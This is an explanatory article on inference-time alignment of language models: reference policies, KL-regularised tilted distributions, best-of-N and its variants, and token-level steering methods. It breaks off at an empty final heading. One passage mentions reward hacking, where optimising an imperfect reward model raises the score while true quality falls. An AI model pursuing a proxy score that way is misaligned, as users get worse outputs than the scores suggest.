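# Inference-time alignment of generative models using a reference policy

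## What is inference-time alignment, and what does the reference policy do?

Inference-time alignment is a family of methods for improving the output of a generative model, such as a chatbot or an image generator, without changing the model itself. "Inference" means running a trained model, and "alignment" here means bringing its output closer to what people want. The model produces candidate outputs, a separate program scores them for quality, and the scores determine which output the user receives or how the model generates the next piece.

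### Policies and rewards

The user gives the model a prompt x, such as a maths question, and the model returns a response y, such as a worked solution. Most models choose partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different responses. A full description of a model's behaviour therefore gives the probability of every possible response to every possible prompt. A model described this way is called a *policy*, written π, and π(y|x) is the probability that it returns response y to prompt x. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with choosing actions to collect reward. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) uses "language model" and "policy" interchangeably.

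The *true reward* r*(x, y) is the quality that people care about. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) gives the correctness of a proof and the helpfulness of a chat reply as examples. An algorithm answering a new prompt cannot observe r*, but it can query a *reward model* r̂, an imperfect estimate of r* that is usually another neural network.

Reward models are usually trained on comparisons, as described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025). People compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. A language model with a small extra layer is then trained to output a single score for each response, so that the preferred response tends to score higher. Training typically uses the standard Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability 1/(1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))), where r₁ and r₂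 are the two scores. This probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so a single score has no meaning on its own.

Sriraman and Block argue that if people only ever report that one response beats another, it is unclear whether any true numerical reward r* exists beyond the ranking. People also disagree about the ranking. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) cites agreement rates between annotators of 68% for summarisation (Stiennon and colleagues) and 72% for instruction following (Ouyang and colleagues). The doubt about r* has little force where a proof checker or software tests can score a response 0 or 1, but it is real for open-ended conversation. Most of the theory still assumes a numerical r* there for convenience.

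### Changing the weights or leaving them alone

The better-known way to use a reward is to train on it. Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers its behaviour depends on. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a model to follow instructions, then fit a reward model to human preferences, and finally produce a new model by adjusting the first one's weights so that responses with high reward scores become more likely.

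Inference-time alignment leaves the model's weights unchanged. The fixed model that generates the candidate responses is the *reference policy*, π_ref, which some papers call the base policy. The simplest method is best-of-N, which draws N responses and returns the one with the highest score. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) distinguishes such whole-response methods from token-level ones, which use the score to adjust the probability of each next token (a word or piece of a word) during generation.

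A fixed model combined with a selection rule is also a policy, because it assigns a probability to every response, even though those probabilities aren't stored in any weights. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) accordingly defines an inference-time algorithm as a map from one policy to another. The same mathematics can therefore describe a trained model and a selected output.

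One of the two main reasons to leave the weights alone is that many of the strongest models are available only through an API, an interface that accepts prompts and returns outputs without exposing the weights. Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026) worked under this restriction in *Agentic Monte Carlo*. They kept the language model fixed and trained a small separate network to predict future reward, which they used to copy promising attempts and drop poor ones. In three simulated environments (online shopping, science experiments and a Minecraft-style crafting game), this method beat prompting alone. With enough computation at test time, it also beat GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method that needs full access to the weights.

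A developer can let customers change a model's weights through an API by offering training as a service. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide describes one such service, in which the customer supplies a grader to score candidate responses and training shifts the weights towards the responses that score well. But OpenAI is closing the service. According to its *Deprecations* page, organisations that had never run a fine-tuning job have been unable to start one since 7 May 2026, and the remaining customers will lose the option on 6 January 2027. For customers without access to fine-tuning, selection and steering at inference time are among the few remaining ways to apply a reward to OpenAI's models.

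The other reason is that objectives change. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) presents inference-time methods as a lighter alternative or complement to reinforcement learning that can adapt as the target reward changes. For example, a company that revises its rules on medical advice can replace its reward model and keep the same language model.

Inference-time alignment requires extra computation each time the model is used. Best-of-N needs N full generations for every prompt, and Singh and Chowdhury (2026) point out in *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* that a fixed N has to be large enough for the hardest prompt in the workload. They say ten samples can be plenty when the model immediately settles on a single answer, while a thousand may be too few when it remains divided. Developers often apply inference-time methods to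 a model they have already trained to follow preferences, so the reference policy may itself have gone through RLHF.

### What the reference policy contributes

For example, a prompt might have only three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference policy gives them probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and their rewards are 0.2, 0.5 and 1. The reference policy is least likely to generate C, the response with the highest reward.

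The first role of the reference policy is to supply candidate responses. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) starts from a reference policy that can produce high-reward responses by chance. When C has probability 0.05, 14 draws give a slightly better than even chance of seeing it at least once, and 45 draws give about 90%. If C had probability one in ten thousand, an even chance would take nearly 7,000 draws. If it had probability zero, no amount of sampling would find it. Huang and colleagues therefore measure how much computation a method uses by the number of responses it draws.

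The reference policy π_ref is also the baseline, since a selection procedure that does no better than a single draw from it wastes computation. Sriraman and Block score a method by its win rate, the probability that its response beats one drawn from the reference policy, with ties counted as half, so the reference policy's own win rate is exactly one half. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, treat the reference policy as a weak model that gives a good response with at least some constant probability, and aim for a procedure that picks a good response almost every time.

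Its third role is to act as an anchor. Hanneke and colleagues note that pretrained models write fluently and have broad knowledge. A method that strays far from such a model can lose both. Korbak and colleagues show that if the only aim is the highest expected reward, the best policy puts all its probability on the single top-scoring response, or spreads it over several if they tie. They call this distribution collapse, and they list cases in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation where training on reward alone made text less fluent or less varied. They argue that a better reward model would not prevent it, because even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, nobody would want a language model that could produce only one text.

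*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives another reason to stay close to the reference policy. The reward model is accurate only on the kind of text it was trained on, which usually comes from the reference policy or a similar one. High scores are less reliable on text that differs greatly from this, and optimizing for them can lead to reward hacking, in which the score rises while true quality falls.

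Because every candidate is drawn from π_ref, none will be gibberish unless the reference policy sometimes writes gibberish. But selection changes how often each kind of response appears, and hard selection can turn a one-in-a-thousand oddity into the usual answer. So the theory needs a measure of how far the distribution of selected responses has moved from π_ref.

### Measuring the distance

The usual measure is the *KL divergence*, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a policy π and a fixed prompt x,

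KL(π, π_ref) = Σ π(y|x) · log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)],

where the sum runs over all responses y. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. In words, draw a response from π, ask how many times more probable it is under π than under π_ref, take the logarithm, and average over many draws. Lambert notes that this is also how practitioners estimate it, since they can sample from a language model but cannot sum over every text.

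The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. This follows from the inequality log t ≤ t − 1, which is strict except at t = 1. Setting t = π_ref(y|x)/π(y|x) and averaging under π gives −KL ≤ 1 − 1 = 0. The order of the two arguments matters because the average is taken under the first. If π gives positive probability to a response that π_ref never produces, KL(π, π_ref) is infinite.

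There is some evidence that KL divergence tracks how much a model forgets during training. Lambert reports experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues in which models trained on a new task lost performance on old ones. The loss correlated strongly (R² = 0.96) with the KL divergence between the original and the trained model, even though the researchers measured the divergence on the new task's prompts. At inference time the weights are fixed, so the model doesn't forget, and the case for using KL divergence rests more on the reward model being reliable only for a limited range of outputs.

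### The best trade-off between reward and distance

With the measure in hand, the aim becomes to maximise

J(π) = E[r] − β · KL(π, π_ref),

where E[r] is the average reward of responses drawn from π, and β > 0 sets the price of each nat of distance. RLHF commonly uses this objective too. Its optimum has an exact formula, and Rafailov and colleagues give the derivation in full. It takes four steps, with the prompt x left out of the notation.

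1. Write both terms as one average under π: J(π) = Σ π(y) · [r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y))].

2. Take out a factor of −β and write r(y)/β as log exp(r(y)/β). The two logarithms then combine: J(π) = −β Σ π(y) · log[π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β))].

3. The expression π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) is not a probability distribution, because it need not sum to 1. Call its sum Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β), and divide by it to get a proper distribution, π_β(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

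4. Replace π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) by Z · π_β(y) in step 2. The logarithm of Z comes out of the sum, which leaves J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π, π_β).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π = π_β. So the unique best policy is

π_β(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

and the best achievable value of the objective is β log Z(x). This is the *tilted distribution*: the reference policy, with each response reweighted by the exponential of its reward. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, stresses how little the argument needs. There is no calculus in it, only the fact that KL divergence is non-negative and vanishes for identical distributions. Step 4 also gives the exact shortfall of any other policy, which is β times its KL divergence from π_β.

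The formula is much older than language models. Physicists know it as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and control theorists arrived at it in the 2000s. According to Dymetman, researchers working on language model training largely rediscovered it independently.

For the three responses, with β = 0.5, the arithmetic is short.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | exp(r/β) | Product | Tilted probability |
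|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.2 | 1.49 | 1.044 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2.72 | 0.680 | 0.32 |
| C | 0.05 | 1.0 | 7.39 | 0.369 | 0.18 |

The products sum to Z ≈ 2.093, and dividing each by Z gives the last column. C is now between three and four times as probable as under the reference policy, but A is still the most probable response, as it was before. Expected reward rises from 0.315 to about 0.44, at a KL divergence of about 0.14 nats, and the win rate against the reference policy is about 0.61. The objective is 0.44 − 0.5 × 0.14 ≈ 0.37, which matches β log Z. The objective is 0.315 for the unchanged reference policy and about −0.5 for always answering C, which gets the full reward of 1 but has a KL divergence of log 20 ≈ 3 nats.

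β controls how far the tilt goes. At β = 5 the probabilities barely move (0.68, 0.26, 0.06). At β = 0.1, C takes 96% of the probability, expected reward reaches 0.98, and the KL divergence is about 2.8 nats. As β falls towards zero, the tilted distribution approaches plain reward maximisation over the responses that π_ref can produce. Adding 10 to every reward would change nothing, because the extra factor appears in each product and in Z and cancels. That is convenient, since reward models trained on comparisons fix only differences between scores. Doubling every reward does matter, and has the same effect as halving β.

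This arithmetic is impossible for real text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 responses of length 100, and Z is a sum over all of them. Wang and colleagues call the direct calculation infeasible for this reason, so practical methods approximate the tilted distribution or aim at some other target. Korbak and colleagues describe two ways to approach the same distribution. Training adjusts the weights to bring the policy close to it, while inference-time methods keep the weights fixed and try to produce samples that look as if they came from it. Inference-time methods can sometimes be used even when the API withholds probabilities. Hwang and colleagues' method requires only the model's samples and a way to estimate reward.

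### Two problems for theory

The derivation works for any reward function r. If r is the reward model r̂, the formula gives the best trade-off for r̂, which may not be the best for the true reward r*, since r* does not appear in the formula.

Theoretical work divides the resulting difficulty into two problems. The first is how to use a given reward model well. Huang and colleagues take r̂ as already built and assume a bound on its average squared error over responses from the reference policy. They then ask how close a method can come to the best true reward, and how many samples it needs. Any such guarantee depends on the error in r̂, and if r̂ is bad enough, no selection rule can compensate for it.

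The second problem is to learn the reward from data as well. Hanneke and colleagues give the learner a reward class, which is a set of possible reward functions, and a finite number of training examples. Each example consists of a prompt, several responses from the reference policy, and labels that mark which responses are good. They restrict rewards to good or bad and ask which reward classes allow the learner to select a good response on new prompts almost every time. The reference policy supplies the responses in the training examples as well as the candidates for new prompts, so a response it rarely generates will also rarely appear in the labelled data.

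## What does choosing the best of several samples do to a model's output?

Best-of-N draws N independent samples from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest score, breaking ties at random. N is its only setting, and the method is simple enough that its effect on the output has an exact formula. We assume for now that the reward model is perfect (r̂ = r*). Huang and colleagues warn that with an imperfect one, naively raising N can make responses worse.

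### The distribution of the winner

In the earlier example, responses A, B and C have reference probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 and rewards 0.2, 0.5 and 1. Best-of-4 returns A only when all four draws are A, which has probability 0.70⁴ ≈ 0.24. It returns A or B when no draw is C, which has probability 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81. Subtracting gives a probability of about 0.57 for B, which leaves about 0.19 for C. Expected reward rises from 0.315 to about 0.52.

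The same subtraction works for any number of responses. Let F(y) be the probability that a single draw scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. Then, if no two responses tie, best-of-N returns y with probability

F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N,

a formula that Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive. It implies that no response becomes more than N times as likely as it was under the reference policy.

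The formula uses the rewards only to rank the responses. If C's reward were 100 instead of 1, best-of-4 would still return it 19% of the time. The tilted distribution also depends on the size of the gaps between rewards. At β ≈ 0.31, it has the same KL divergence from the reference policy as best-of-4 (about 0.46 nats), but it returns C about 33% of the time and has an expected reward of 0.56.

| N | A | B | C | Expected reward | KL (nats) | log N − (N−1)/N | Win rate | N/(N+1) |
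|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.19 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| 16 | 0.00 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 1.58 | 1.84 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 64 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 2.78 | 3.17 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

### The KL formula is an upper bound

In the example with N = 4, the KL divergence of best-of-N from its reference policy is 0.46 nats. For years, papers gave log N − (N−1)/N as the exact value, but that formula gives 0.64 nats here.

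The formula can be derived by placing the responses on a line from 0 to 1 in order of increasing reward. A covers the stretch from 0 to 0.70, B the stretch from 0.70 to 0.95, and C the rest. Sampling from the reference policy is then the same as picking a uniformly random point u and taking the response at that point. Best-of-N picks N points and keeps the largest, which has density N·u^(N−1). The KL divergence of the largest point from a uniform one is the average of log(N·u^(N−1)), or log N + (N−1)·E[log u]. For the largest of N points, E[log u] = −1/N, so the divergence is log N − (N−1)/N.

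But this measures the shift in the points, and users see responses. Within C's stretch, best-of-N favours points near 1 over points near 0.95, which adds to the divergence between points even though they all produce the same response. Merging outcomes can never increase a KL divergence (the data-processing inequality), so the formula is an upper bound on the divergence between responses.

The gap between the formula and the actual KL divergence can be very large. Beirami and colleagues give the example of a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. The KL divergence is at most log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats for any N, while the formula gives 5.9 nats at N = 1,000. The same figures apply to long computer programs scored by a pass/fail test if half of the reference policy's programs pass. Selection then changes how often the output passes but not the relative frequencies of the passing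 programs.

The formula is accurate when there are no ties and every response is improbable. If no response has probability above δ, the error is at most 2N(N−1)δ, which is about 0.0005 nats for N = 16 and δ = one in a million. The formula fails when N is large compared with 1/p, where p is the reference probability of the best response, and the error then grows like log(Np). In tests with the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, Beirami and colleagues found the formula loose even at N ≈ 20 for prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", where a few answers have most of the probability.

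Published curves of reward against KL divergence that relied on the formula therefore overstate how far best-of-N moves the output distribution from the reference policy, and its real trade-off between reward and divergence is at least as good as the curves show. Theorists still use the formula as a bound. For example, *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) uses it to compare best-of-N with the tilted distribution as outputs grow long.

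### How often the winner beats a fresh draw

If there are no ties, best-of-N beats a single response from the reference policy with probability N/(N+1). The N samples and the opposing response all come from the same policy, so each of the N + 1 responses is equally likely to be the best, and the opposing response wins with probability 1/(N+1).

Ties lower this figure. Suppose three of the four candidates in best-of-4 tie with the opponent for the top score. A random choice among the four tied responses would favour best-of-4 three to one, but the win rate counts the tie as half a win. N/(N+1) is therefore an upper bound too. In the two-output example, best-of-4 wins 74% of the time, while the bound is 80%. As N grows, the win rate approaches 1 − p/2, so it cannot exceed 0.75 in that example.

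Each additional sample raises the win rate by less than the one before, while compute grows in proportion to N. Without ties, the win rate is 90% with 9 samples, 95% with 19, and 99% with 99.

### Exact sampling from the tilted distribution

The tilted distribution gives the best trade-off between reward and KL divergence. Best-of-N does not in general sample from it, but rejection sampling does if an upper bound R_max on the reward is known. Rejection sampling draws a response y from π_ref, accepts it with probability exp((r(y) − R_max)/β), and draws again if y is rejected. The probability that a given attempt draws and accepts y is proportional to π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β), so accepted responses follow the tilted distribution.

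Rejection sampling can require many draws. Averaged over responses, the acceptance probability is Z·exp(−R_max/β), where Z is the normalising sum from the tilted distribution, so the expected number of draws is exp(R_max/β)/Z. In the example this is about 3.5 at β = 0.5 and 19 at β = 0.1. It stays below 20 however small β becomes, because one draw in twenty is C and C is always accepted. Real prompts may have no such common top response. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and high-reward responses are so rare that Z stays close to 1, the expected number of draws at β = 0.1 is about e¹⁰, or 22,000. Overestimating R_max increases the number further.

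Beirami and colleagues analyse a cruder version of best-of-N called rewind-and-repeat, which draws responses until one reaches a fixed reward threshold. If a single draw passes with probability w, the method needs 1/w draws on average, has a KL divergence of log(1/w), and wins against the reference policy with probability 1 − w/2. In the example, a threshold of 0.5 accepts B and C, so w = 0.30. The method then uses 3.3 draws on average, fewer than best-of-4, and gets a higher expected reward (0.58) and win rate (0.85). But its KL divergence is 1.2 nats, compared with 0.46 for best-of-4. Beirami and colleagues also find more generally that best-of-N gives a better win rate for a given KL divergence, while rewind-and-repeat raises reward more for a given amount of computation.

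### Soft best-of-N

Soft best-of-N also draws N candidates, but instead of always returning the top one, it uses a softmax, picking candidate yᵢ with probability proportional to exp(r̂(yᵢ)/β). In *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*, Mayrink Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) show that this becomes ordinary best-of-N as β falls to zero. For very large β, it returns a random candidate, which is the same as one draw from the reference policy. With β fixed, it approaches the tilted distribution as N grows.

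With N = 4 and β = 0.5, soft best-of-N returns A, B and C with probabilities of about 0.57, 0.32 and 0.11, compared with 0.50, 0.32 and 0.18 under the tilted distribution. Soft best-of-N returns C less often because four draws usually contain no C, and reweighting the candidates cannot add one.

The KL divergence of the tilted distribution from soft best-of-N shrinks in proportion to 1/N, and Mayrink Verdun and colleagues prove that no faster rate holds in general. For rewards between 0 and 1, the divergence is at most sinh²(1/(2β))/N. By this bound, guaranteeing a divergence below 0.1 nats takes 14 samples at β = 0.5 and about 55,000 at β = 0.1. Rejection sampling needs exponentially more draws as 1/β grows. Soft best-of-N always stops after N draws, but when β is small, N may be far too few to approximate the tilted distribution well.

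Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, study the distance from the reference policy instead. They rescale every reward to its quantile among the reference policy's responses, so that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and prove that

KL(soft best-of-N, π_ref) ≤ log[N / (1 + (N−1)·exp(−1/β))].

The bound is zero for very large β, as it should be, and rises to log N as β falls to zero. In that second limit it is weaker than log N − (N−1)/N, as the paper acknowledges. It can also be loose at intermediate β. For N = 4 and β = 0.5, the bound is 1.05 nats, while the actual value in the three-response example is 0.05 nats.

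Their other main result concerns *regret*, here the gap in expected true reward between the best possible policy and the one in use. They allow the reward model to be wrong. Let C* be 1 divided by the reference probability of the truly best responses, and Ĉ the same quantity for the responses that the reward model scores highest. Then the regret of soft best-of-N is at most

√ε_β · (√C* + √Ĉ) + √(2·log(1 + (Ĉ−1)/N)) + β·log C*.

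Here ε_β is an average of the reward model's squared error that puts more weight on large errors as β falls. In the limit of ordinary best-of-N, it equals the largest squared error on any response. The middle term comes from having only N samples. Lowering β therefore shrinks the last term and increases the first. With a perfect reward model, the first term vanishes and ordinary best-of-N has the better bound, but with a flawed one, an intermediate β can do better.

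This argument compares upper bounds, which can be far above the actual regret. The 2025 workshop version of *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* proves the same kind of bound without rescaling the rewards, so the bound applies to a pass/fail task. If the reference policy is right 5% of the time and the reward model is perfect, best-of-190 has a regret bound of 0.44. Its actual regret is the chance that all 190 draws are wrong, which is 0.95^190, or about 0.00006. The lower bound in the 2026 version has this exponential form when the reward model is perfect. For long free-form text, the single best response may be so improbable that C* is extremely large. The upper bound then exceeds 1 and gives no information.

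Aminian and colleagues also ran an experiment with a small language model, Olmo-2 1B, sampling its responses to prompts from a dataset designed to test for unsafe answers. They used another language model's judgement of harmlessness as the true reward. With a weak reward model, ordinary best-of-N got worse at large N, and softening the choice reduced the damage. But the effect was small, as the scores plotted for the weak reward model range only from about 0.48 to 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.50 to 0.85 for a strong one.

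### Making the samples cheaper

All these methods generate N complete responses. *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (Sun, Haider and colleagues, 2024) puts practical values of N between 4 and 128, and notes that matching the best trained models of the time could take thousands.

Speculative rejection reduces the computation best-of-N needs by abandoning weak candidates early. It starts far more responses than the graphics processor (GPU) has memory to finish. Whenever memory is about to run out, the reward model scores the unfinished responses and the algorithm drops the lowest-scoring fraction. This works to the extent that early scores predict final ones. In one test with 1,000 responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, dropping those that scored below a cutoff after 256 tokens would have saved about 85.5% of the tokens and kept the response with the highest final score. That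 cutoff was chosen with hindsight. In a real run, the cutoff must be set without knowing the final scores, so the algorithm can drop a response that starts badly and ends well. Still, on the AlpacaFarm instruction dataset, best-of-N needed 16 to 32 GPUs to match the reward that speculative rejection reached on one GPU at similar speed.

A small model can also write the drafts. In standard *speculative decoding*, a small model proposes several tokens and a large model checks them all in one pass, accepting or replacing them so that the output keeps the large model's distribution. *Reward-Guided Speculative Decoding for Efficient LLM Reasoning* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a variant that does not preserve this distribution. The small model writes one reasoning step, a reward model scores it, and the large model rewrites the step only if the score is below a threshold. This used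 up to 4.4 times less arithmetic than running the large model alone. The theoretical guarantee is only that the expected reward is at least as high as the small model's.

Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis (2025), in *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs*, aim at the large model's tilted distribution. They draw N candidate steps from the small model π_S and apply soft best-of-N with a corrected score,

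r(y) + β·log(π_B(y)/π_S(y)),

where π_B is the large model. The correction raises the score of steps that the small model writes too rarely and lowers the score of those it writes too often. Putting the corrected score into the softmax turns π_S·exp(score/β) into π_B·exp(r/β), which is the target. The large model has to compute the probability of each draft, which is much faster than writing it. If the chosen step's corrected score is too low, the large model generates N candidates of its own.

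With Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 14 billion parameters and N = 16, Geuter and colleagues' method produced 51% more reasoning steps per second than soft best-of-N on the large model, with a 3% relative loss of accuracy. It also took more steps per problem, so it saved at most 28% of total time in their tests. In the same setting, their implementation of Liao and colleagues' method was faster per step, but it accepted 98% of the small model's steps and was about as accurate as soft best-of-N on the small model alone. Geuter and colleagues prove that their drafts approach the target as N grows, but at their setting (β = 0.05 in the notation used here) the theorem requires more than 10¹⁷ drafts to come within one nat, and they used at most 256.

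Other methods reduce computation by drawing fewer responses on easy prompts. Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, draw one batch and then decide whether a second would help enough to justify the extra computation and waiting time. If the best response so far is at quantile u of the reference policy's scores, M more draws raise the quantile by an average of (1 − u) − (1 − u^(M+1))/(M+1). Four more draws raise it by an average of 0.22 when u is 0.6, but only 0.005 when u is 0.95. A slow first batch suggests that the server is busy and a second batch would also be slow, so the method then stops at a lower quantile. In simulations on a preference benchmark, it matched best-of-N's reward with less computation and waiting overall, and taking account of waiting time helped most when delays varied widely.

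Stopping early seems to save less computation on problems with checkable answers. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) reports savings between 2% and 28%, often with little or no loss of accuracy.

Scoring also takes time, since a reward model may be as large as the model that generates the responses. *Query-Centric Optimization of AI Workflows via Approximate Query Processing and Proxy Models* (2026) scores only a random subset of the candidates, which cuts estimated scoring time by a factor of 1.9 to 8 with quality close to that of scoring them all. Scoring a random 8 of 16 candidates misses the top one half the time, but it is equivalent to best-of-8, which has a win rate of 89% if there are no ties, compared with 94% for best-of-16.

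## How can text be steered while it is being written?

Best-of-N scores only complete responses and keeps only one. Steering uses the reward earlier, to change the probability of each next token or short block of tokens. The usual target is still the tilted distribution, which is defined over whole responses but factors exactly into next-token probabilities.

### From whole responses to single tokens

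Let s be a partial response, or prefix, and let sv be the same prefix with the token v added. The *soft value* of s is

V(s) = β · log E[exp(r/β) | s],

where the average runs over the completions that the reference policy would write after s. For a complete response, V is just the reward r. The next-token rule follows in three steps.

1. Add up the tilted probabilities of all responses that begin with s. Each is π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β)/Z, and π_ref(y) is π_ref(s) times the probability of the remaining text. The sum is therefore π_ref(s)·exp(V(s)/β)/Z.

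2. The same sum for responses that begin with sv is π_ref(sv)·exp(V(sv)/β)/Z.

3. Dividing the second sum by the first gives the probability of v after s:

π_β(v|s) = π_ref(v|s) · exp((V(sv) − V(s))/β).

V(s) is the same for every candidate token, so it only normalises the probabilities. Given the soft values, a program can sample from the tilted distribution in a single pass by multiplying each next-token probability by exp(V(sv)/β) and rescaling the results to sum to 1.

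For example, suppose the first token is a or b, each with probability 1/2. After a, the reward is 1 or 0 with equal probability. After b, it is always 0.6. With β = 0.2, the average of exp(r/β) is about 74.7 after a and 20.1 after b. The soft values are about 0.86 and 0.60, and the steered model chooses a with probability 74.7/(74.7 + 20.1), or about 79%.

Plain expected reward reverses the ranking, with 0.5 for token a and 0.6 for the other token, and using it in the same formula reduces the probability of choosing a to only 38%. The plain average correctly predicts the average reward if the reference policy writes the rest of the response without steering. But under the tilted distribution the steering continues, and over 99% of the responses that begin with a earn the reward of 1. Guiding by plain averages therefore doesn't sample from the tilted distribution. Even if the later steering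 is exact, the expected reward with this method is 0.75 in this example, compared with 0.91 for the tilted distribution.

The difference between soft values and averages matters less for pass/fail rewards. If p is the chance that the reference policy completes s correctly, then exp(V(s)/β) = 1 + p·(exp(1/β) − 1). This rises with p, so both rank prefixes identically and differ only in how strongly they steer.

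Steering text as it is written can greatly reduce the amount of sampling needed. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) analyses a toy model equivalent to writing a string of digits, each 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, where only strings without a 3 are valid. For 100 digits, drawing whole strings until one is valid takes about 4 × 10¹⁷ attempts on average. With exact prefix values, the program can reject each 3 as it appears, which takes about 150 single-digit draws on average.

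Computing exact soft values for real text would require averaging over every possible completion, so all practical methods use a substitute. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* writes the common rule as log π_ref(v|s) plus w times a score for sv, where w plays the role of 1/β. Methods differ mainly in the source of that score, which can be a reward model, a value function trained for the purpose, preference data, or the difference between two small language models.

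### Using a reward model on unfinished text

The simplest substitute is an ordinary reward model. *ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) takes the k most likely next tokens, appends each to the text so far, and runs the reward model on each result. It then adds the reward, multiplied by a weight w, to the language model's score for the token. The greedy version keeps the token with the highest total, and a second version samples one of the k tokens.

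On a dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, greedy ARGS with the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model raised the average reward by 19.56% over ordinary greedy decoding, which always takes the likeliest token. However, this reward was computed with the same reward model that guided the text. GPT-4, used as a separate judge on 300 prompts, rated the ARGS reply as better than or equal to the greedy one 64.33% of the time. The figure was 54% to 55% against two standard random sampling methods. These percentages count ties as full successes, so the last two results are compatible with no advantage for ARGS.

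The average reward rose with w up to a point and then fell. Khanov and colleagues suggest that a large w favours short-term reward over coherence. Under the formula above, exact steering needs the soft value of the prefix, which is 0.86 for the lone token a in the example. A related weakness is that a reward model trained to compare finished responses may not return this value for a fragment. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) limits the damage from strong steering by capping the reward.

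ARGS needs k reward-model evaluations per token, though they can run in parallel. Khanov and colleagues report that ARGS increased generation time by a factor of 1.9 with k = 10 and a 2.7-billion-parameter model. Their results predate 2025 and come from models far weaker than current ones, but *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) still uses greedy ARGS with k = 25 as its token-level baseline.

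### Training a value function for prefixes

In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023) train a separate network, the prefix scorer, to predict the reward that a partial response will earn once it is complete. They compare two ways of training it. The first trains the score of each prefix to match the final reward of the response it came from. The second trains each prefix's score to match the average score over possible next tokens, weighted by the reference policy's probabilities, and uses the true reward only at the end of the response.

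Both aim at the plain expected reward rather than the soft value. This is correct for Mudgal and colleagues' objective, which trades off expected reward against KL divergence one token at a time and assumes that the reference policy writes the rest. They acknowledge that this objective is more restrictive than the whole-response one. In the example above, their rule gives the 38% figure.

The scorer can adjust each next-token probability or choose between blocks of tokens. The blockwise version draws K continuations of M tokens, keeps the one with the highest score, and repeats until the response is complete. Users can see the first block after M tokens, whereas best-of-N has to finish every response before showing one.

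Mudgal and colleagues tested both versions, token-by-token and blockwise, on a small model, PaLM 2-XXS. When the reward was simply the length of the response, blockwise decoding with K = 6 gave about the same length and KL divergence as best-of-50. Length is an unusually easy reward because it has no noise and can be predicted well from a prefix. For helpfulness and harmlessness, token-by-token control improved responses only a little, while blockwise control improved them substantially. Blockwise control still fell short of best-of-N, both here and on summarisation. A likely reason is that the prefix scorers were less accurate than the ordinary reward model. On held-out pairs of complete responses, they picked the one that people preferred about 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model.

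A prefix scorer trained with one language model can be reused with some others. In the same study, a scorer trained with PaLM 2-XXS also worked on larger PaLM 2 models, where blockwise decoding performed about as well as best-of-N. Shorter blocks generally gave a worse trade-off between win rate and KL divergence. All these results predate 2025.

*Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) tries to improve the training. It criticises the practice of fitting each prefix's value to the reward of the one response that followed it, since a prefix's value is an average over many possible continuations. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the fit would still converge to that average, so the problem is noise in limited data. The paper instead fits only the combined value of all the prefixes in a response to the final reward, and reports better value estimates and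 better alignment. This looser constraint has a drawback in principle, because many different sets of prefix values can have the same total.

### Learning soft values from preferences

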